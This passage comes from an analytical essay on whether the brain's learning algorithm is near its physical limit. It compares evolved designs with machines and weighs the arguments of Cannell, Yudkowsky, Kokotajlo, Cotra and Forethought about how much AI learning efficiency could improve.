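Neither result by itself shows who has the better learning algorithm. If a machine outperforms every person at a task, people can't be at the limit of final ability on it, but the machine's advantage may come from more data, memory or computation. A child's advantage per word may come from inherited knowledge or from seeing and touching the world. A fair test of the algorithms would have to match all of these. BabyLM limits the number of words and how often a model can read them, but as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes,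 it doesn't limit computation.

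## Where the brain's learning belongs

Ten of the evolved designs examined so far have a calculable physical limit. The table lists them from least headroom to most, followed by learning, for which nobody can calculate a limit.

| Quantity | Physical limit | Organism | Best machine | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an ATP's energy turned into work | 100% | close to 100%, F1 motor | – | about 1.0 |
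| Finest stripes seen through a 2 mm pupil | 63 pairs per degree | 60 pairs, human eye | a good lens reaches the limit | about 1.05 |
| Share of spike entropy that carries information | 100% | 50–90%, fly and frog neurons | – | 1.1–2 |
| Share of fuel energy turned into movement | 100% | 21–45% of ATP, muscle | over 90% of electricity, bare motor | 2–5 |
| Share of photons counted | 100% | 33%, one rod | over 90% | 3 |
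| Share of a year's sunlight stored as fuel | about 40% | 1%, crop | 13–15%, panels and electrolyser | 40 |
| Share of available information about a shallow gradient | 100% | 1.4%, *E. coli* | – | 70 |
| Catalytic efficiency, per molar per second | $10^8$–$10^9$ | $10^5$, median enzyme | $2\times10^4$, computer-guided design | 1,000–10,000 |
| Energy of one synaptic operation, in joules | $5\times10^{-20}$ | $3\times10^{-14}$ to $3\times10^{-13}$ | $8\times10^{-14}$, chip | 600,000–6 million |
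| Signal speed, in metres per second | 300 million | 100, fastest axons | 150 million, wire | 3 million |
| Words needed to master a grammar | unknown | about 50 million, child | more than 100 million | unknown |

Five of the ten designs come within a factor of ten of the limit. The headrooms span more than six orders of magnitude, so their average is a poor guide to the next case. The choice of rows also affects both the count and the average, since thousands of enzymes share one row while human vision has two. To place learning, we can use the six questions about selection and growth to see which of these designs it resembles in the ways that affect headroom.

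### The checklist applied to learning

Learning involves several traits of very different ages. *Synaptic plasticity*, the change in a synapse's strength with experience, is probably more than half a billion years old, and insects and people both depend on it. Language and the other abilities that set people apart are very recent, so they belong in a different category from plasticity.

| Question | Synaptic plasticity | Language and other recent abilities |
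|---|---|---|
| Has one quantity mattered for a long time? | partly: learning in fewer trials helps, but each species learns different things | not for long |
| Would a small improvement still help? | less, once an animal quickly learns the common dangers | probably |
| Can it improve in small, harmless steps? | with difficulty, because one mechanism serves many circuits | unknown |
| Can it improve without harming other traits? | often not: faster learning can overwrite old memories | often not: big brains and long childhoods are risky |
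| Were the steps above the drift barrier, with enough generations? | yes, in many large populations | doubtful |
| Could a body grow the better design? | not if it needs signals a synapse can't receive | same problem |

The case that plasticity is close to the best its constraints allow rests on how old it is and how many kinds of animals use it. An animal that needed twenty meals to learn that a berry was poisonous would leave fewer offspring than one that needed two. In simple learning tasks, people's average learning rates were also close to those of an ideal Bayesian learner.

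But a synapse near its constrained optimum could still be far from the physical limit because it lacks information. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses and the only signal it receives is whether the whole animal did well or badly. It can vary its synapses at random and keep the changes that coincide with success, but the effect of each synapse is hidden among the effects of the other 9,999. The neuron therefore needs roughly 10,000 trials to find the direction of improvement that a computer can calculate from one trial by tracing the error back through a network. Real synapses probably receive better signals than this, though nobody knows how much better. Plasticity may therefore be like the bee's eye, which is close to the best its design allows but sees far less detail than a camera.

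There is less reason to think that recent abilities are near even the constrained optimum. Nobody knows when language began, but suppose it was 300,000 years ago, or about 12,000 generations. In an effective population of 10,000, a particular one-letter mutation with a 1% advantage would take about 200,000 generations to arise and go on to spread. Some improvement is still likely, because selection could also use variants that people already carried and many different mutations might have helped, but there has been little time for refinement.

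Language learning could still be close to optimal if children do it with much older machinery. Evolution would then have had hundreds of millions of years to improve the learning rule, and only its use for language would be new. Languages also change to suit their learners, because each generation passes on the forms it managed to learn. Where language learning belongs therefore depends on how much it relies on specialised circuits, which Byrnes and Pinker disagree about.

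### Cannell and Yudkowsky on the brain's software

Cannell thinks the brain is probably near-optimal in data efficiency, by which he means the improvement in its predictions per bit of sensory data and per unit of computation. A learner that needed half the examples but a thousand times the computation wouldn't beat the brain by this measure. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) argues that evolution explored the possible designs for intelligent circuits over hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in distant lineages. Human researchers then arrived at the same solution, neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference, so Cannell thinks dramatically better software is unlikely to exist.

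Convergence of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks. Compound eyes also evolved more than once, yet they are about 100 times less sharp than a camera lens as wide as the eye. Repeated evolution shows that a design is easy to reach from where animals start, with the materials they have. Engineers' use of neural networks isn't independent evidence either, because they took the idea from brains.

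Cannell also compares amounts of computation. He credits the brain with about $10^{14}$ synaptic operations per second, each worth up to 100 ordinary ones, over a training period of a billion seconds (32 years). That makes

$$10^{14}\times10^{9}=10^{23}\quad\text{to}\quad10^{25}$$

operations. He thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, had used about $10^{25}$ and far more data than a person gets, yet it had only some of a person's abilities. This suggests that the brain's software was better than GPT-4's. It can't show that the brain's software is near the best possible, because GPT-4 wasn't the best possible either.

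He supports his general view of biology with an experiment in which the alga *Chlorella* reached 46.8% efficiency, compared with 47.6% for the best research solar cells. The two figures can't be for the same task, because photosynthesis loses too much energy to store 46.8% of the energy in sunlight.

Cannell writes that he has found "potential for perhaps a few OOM improvement" (orders of magnitude) in AI software, but he expects that just reaching powerful AI will use up much of it. *Brain Efficiency* likewise concludes that if the brain is near practical limits, hardware that merely equals it has little room left for rapid acceleration.

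A commenter on Cannell's 2023 post objected that if efficient brains rule out large sudden gains, people shouldn't have pulled so far ahead of other animals, whose brains are presumably efficient too. Cannell replied that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that language made the difference by letting each generation learn from earlier ones, a transition that can happen only once. This is consistent with the brain having an efficient learning algorithm. But it also means that better data and communication once produced an enormous gain with much the same algorithm, so an efficient algorithm doesn't by itself rule out large gains.

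Yudkowsky expects the brain's software to be less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quotes his reasoning, which is based on age and complexity. He isn't surprised that ATP synthase is efficient, because it is over 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Neurons are younger and, by his estimate, waste far more energy. The software for general intelligence is younger still and much more complicated, so he expects it to be further from its limit.

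A trait's age alone is a poor guide to how much it could still improve. Rubisco is billions of years old and still slow, while *E. coli* adjusted its production of β-galactosidase to new conditions within 500 generations. Yudkowsky's argument improves if we add the other conditions on the checklist, such as conflicting demands and the number of traits that each mutation disturbs. It then applies well to language and long-range planning, but less well to plasticity, which isn't recent. He gives no calculation for his figure of 1% in that passage, and we can't derive one from the checklist.

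Yudkowsky also expects the speed of chips to allow algorithms that run their steps one after another and need less computation. Cannell replies that efficient modern chips are highly parallel, and that successful AI systems use shallow, parallel networks much like the brain. That describes present systems fairly, but leaves open whether somebody could find a better algorithm that needs long sequences of steps.

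### Kokotajlo on birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the forecaster Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity, its efficiency and our poor understanding of it don't show that human-level AI is far off, as many people claim. Kokotajlo thinks the brain would look the same even if a simple neural network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, could match it. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal, and an animal with a childhood ten times as long would probably die before reaching adulthood. Selection would therefore favour clever circuits and instincts in a small brain instead.

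Kokotajlo supports this with a graph of engines before and after the first powered aeroplanes. Engine power per kilogram rose steadily, and planes first flew at about the time it matched that of bird muscle, though inventors still didn't fully understand how birds soared or steered. He concludes that engine power determined the decade in which the first plane was built, and that insight only determined who built it.

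He treats sample efficiency the same way. Machines need more data than people do to learn, but this delays AI only if human sample efficiency is necessary for useful AI and will stay out of reach for a long time. He sketches a defense of both conditions. For instance, running a company or designing chips offers few examples to learn from, and the world may change before a slow learner has seen enough of them. He isn't convinced, because in 1895 someone could have made an equally plausible case about the energy efficiency of birds.

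Kokotajlo cites AI Impacts figures that rate the albatross as more energy-efficient than the 747, but those figures leave out the energy the bird takes from the wind. His point still holds, because an airliner that used twice as much fuel would still have carried passengers. He calls flight weak evidence and would like to see more cases in which engineers copied something from nature.

His argument is about how hard it is to build a machine that works, not about headroom. The Wright brothers' plane flew even though it was far from the best possible plane. Similarly, a machine could match people at most jobs while learning less efficiently than a child, and its success would not show how much better than a child the best learner could be.

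### Christiano, Cotra and a constant gap

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared natural devices with artificial ones to estimate how far human designs typically are from evolved ones. Ajeya Cotra drew on his comparison in her 2020 AI forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She combined several biological estimates of how much computation AI would need. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she estimated a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and 50% by 2052.

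To use the brain as a guide, Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient AI was. She put the gap at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, plus or minus one, or roughly 300 times. *Open Thread 422* (2026), on the same blog, reports an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. He notes that her reference points included dialysis machines (less efficient than kidneys), solar panels (more efficient than leaves), and the energy efficiency of a V100, an Nvidia chip. Most of these had little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020. He argues that the method would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although the algorithms were bound to change.

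The comparison works only if the gap between natural and artificial designs is about the same in every field at a given time. One objection on LessWrong is that nobody has a good reason to expect this. A possible reason is that evolution and engineers are both far from the best designs, so the gap depends mostly on how much each has searched. If so, the gap should also have been similar across fields in 1950, and engineers should have closed it at similar rates.

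The combined table is evidence against a constant gap between evolved and engineered designs. Designed enzymes are about five times behind the median natural enzyme, chips and synapses use roughly the same energy per operation, solar fuel is more than ten times ahead of crops, and wires are a million times ahead of axons. These gaps cover more than six orders of magnitude, whereas Cotra's range covers two. The fields differ in how much evolution and engineers have each optimized their designs, but a forecaster would need to know how much each has optimized learning, and doesn't.

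*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), also on Astral Codex Ten, uses a review by John Crox to examine why Cotra's forecast dates now look about twenty years too late. She expected *effective compute*, the amount of computation adjusted for how well software uses it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from software rather than the device comparison. She had expected computation to become 30% more productive each year, and it became 200% more productive. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and had said openly that she had researched this part least.

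Growth that fast makes the exact size of the gap less important. Crossing 2.5 orders of magnitude takes 4.5 years at 3.6-fold a year and 2.4 years at 10.7-fold, so a tenfold error in the gap would have moved the date by only one or two years. Measuring AI progress directly mattered far more for estimating that date than the analogy with kidneys and leaves.

### Four to ten orders of magnitude

In an analysis for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could learn 4 to 10 orders of magnitude better than people. They multiply seven factors, of which three concern the experience a brain gets, three its learning algorithm, and one cooperation between learners.

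| Factor | Improvement | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Data and coordination** | | |
| Much more experience per synapse | 10–100,000 times | a law measured on language models, applied to brains |
| More of the experience relevant to the task | 3–10 times | people study for at most 8 hours a day on average |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 times | a guess |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3–10 times | a guess |
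| **Brain's algorithm** | | |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3–100 times | known constraints, guessed effect |
| Combining the best human variation | 3–10 times | real variation, extended beyond anyone alive |
| A fundamentally better algorithm | 3–30 times | mainly the analogy with other evolved designs |

The three algorithm factors multiply to between 27 and 30,000, or 1.4 to 4.5 orders of magnitude. The other four multiply to between 270 and 3 billion, or 2.4 to 9.5 orders of magnitude. All seven together give about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought lowered the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some gains might have been counted twice. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), an earlier note, gave 4 to 12. Changing the upper end by a factor of 100 in six months is reasonable for rough work,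 but it shows how little evidence there is to constrain the estimate.

All seven factors matter for forecasting AI, because developers can improve an AI's data as well as its algorithm. But only the algorithm factors are relevant to whether the brain is a near-optimal learner.

The largest factor, more experience per synapse, is also the one with the most mathematics behind it. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained language models of many sizes, including one called Chinchilla, and fitted a formula for a model's prediction error:

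$$L=1.69+\frac{406}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{411}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $D$ is the number of *tokens*, or pieces of words, in the training text. Forethought treats the brain's $10^{14}$ synapses as parameters and counts one piece of data per second for 30 years, or about $10^9$. With those values the middle term is 0.007 and the last is 1.24, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from too little data. A smaller model with more data could reach the same error with far less computation, a saving Forethought puts at 4.5 orders of magnitude.

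The smaller model given by the formula would have about 250 million parameters and be trained on 8 billion tokens. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, came in versions of about that size, and none was close to a person in general ability, so the formula doesn't describe brains, at least with these inputs. Counting one piece of data per second is also arbitrary. If a second of sight and sound held a million useful pieces, the brain would have nearly the optimal amount of data under the formula, and most of the saving would disappear. Forethought acknowledges that the best balance for a brain might be completely different.

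The human-variation factor is better supported than it may seem. In a comment on his 2023 post, Cannell argued that ability levels off at the top, since none of the 100 billion people who have ever lived was ten times as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. But the absence of such people is weak evidence of a ceiling, because chance rarely combines many favourable genes. Suppose 1,000 gene variants each had an equal, independent effect on ability, and each person had an even chance of inheriting the better version of each. The best of 100 billion people would be about 6.7 standard deviations above average, while someone with every better version would be about 32 above it. The effects might stop adding up long before that, so the calculation doesn't show how capable such a person would be. A more capable person also doesn't necessarily have a more efficient learning algorithm.

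Forethought cites the detour of the giraffe's laryngeal nerve as a sign that evolution can miss good solutions, and so may have missed a fundamentally better learning algorithm. But nobody has measured how much the detour harms a giraffe, so the example can't support any particular size of improvement, such as a factor of 3 or 30. Forethought also notes that the genome can specify at most about a billion bits of learning algorithm, whereas an AI could write a much longer one. A longer algorithm could be better, but the difference in length doesn't show that a better one exists.

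Forethought calls the distance to the limit a "massive remaining uncertainty" and gives one reason for doubt: no recorded gain in training efficiency comes near this size. The best example it found was a hundredfold improvement for GPT-2 over three years.

### How much the analogy should change our minds

A small calculation can show how much weight the other organs deserve. Every probability in it is illustrative. Call the brain's learning "near" if its algorithm is within a factor of ten of the best possible with the same computation, and "far" otherwise. Suppose we start with no preference, at odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how much better each piece of evidence fits one hypothesis than the other:

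$$\frac{P(\text{near}\mid E)}{P(\text{far}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{far})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{near})}{P(E\mid\text{far})}.$$

If selection is strong enough to perfect learning, it has probably perfected many other organs too. Suppose 60% of organs are near their physical limits if learning is near its own, and 40% are if learning is far from it. Each organ found near its limit then multiplies the odds that learning is near its limit by $0.6/0.4=1.5$. If five independent organs, chosen at random, are all near their limits, the odds are multiplied by $1.5^5\approx7.6$, which raises the probability that learning is near its limit from 50% to 88%.

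Now suppose someone examined more than five organs and mentioned only five that were near their limits. We then know only that at least five of the organs were near their limits, which is likely in either world if they examined enough organs.

| Organs examined | Odds multiplied by | Probability that learning is near |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 69% |
| 20 | 1.05 | 51% |

Picking the best five of twenty organs provides almost no evidence. Reporting every result makes the evidence useful again, but it also includes the organs far from their limits. Each of those multiplies the odds by $0.4/0.6$, so the five far designs in the combined table exactly cancel the five near ones, and the probability stays at 50%.

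Correlation weakens the evidence as well. The rod and the sharpness of the human eye both come from vision in vertebrates, so they aren't two independent trials of natural selection. A rough rule from survey statistics treats $n$ cases with an average correlation of $\rho$ as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five cases count as 1.7. Even without any hand-picking, they would then multiply the odds by about 2 and raise the probability to 66% instead of 88%.

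The 60% and 40% may also be too far apart, because learning has neither a single quantity to improve nor a limit like the one optics sets for eyes. If the two shares were 52% and 48%, five independent, randomly chosen successes would raise the probability to only 60%.

A direct test of learners could change the probability much more. In one possible test, a machine with a child's starting knowledge, a child's experience and no more computation than a brain would try to master a language from a thirtieth as much speech. If learning is far from its physical limit, the chance that the machine succeeds might be 30%. If learning is near the limit, the chance might be 1%, to allow for a mistake in the experiment. Success would then divide the odds that learning is near the limit by 30. Someone who had reached 88% from the five organs would drop to about 20%.

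A machine's failure would be less informative. With the same numbers, the chance of failure is 99% if learning is near and still 70% if it is far, because engineers may not have found the better algorithm yet. One failure multiplies the odds that learning is near by 1.4, which raises the probability from 50% to 59%. The shortfall of the BabyLM models should count for less, because they and children learn under different conditions.
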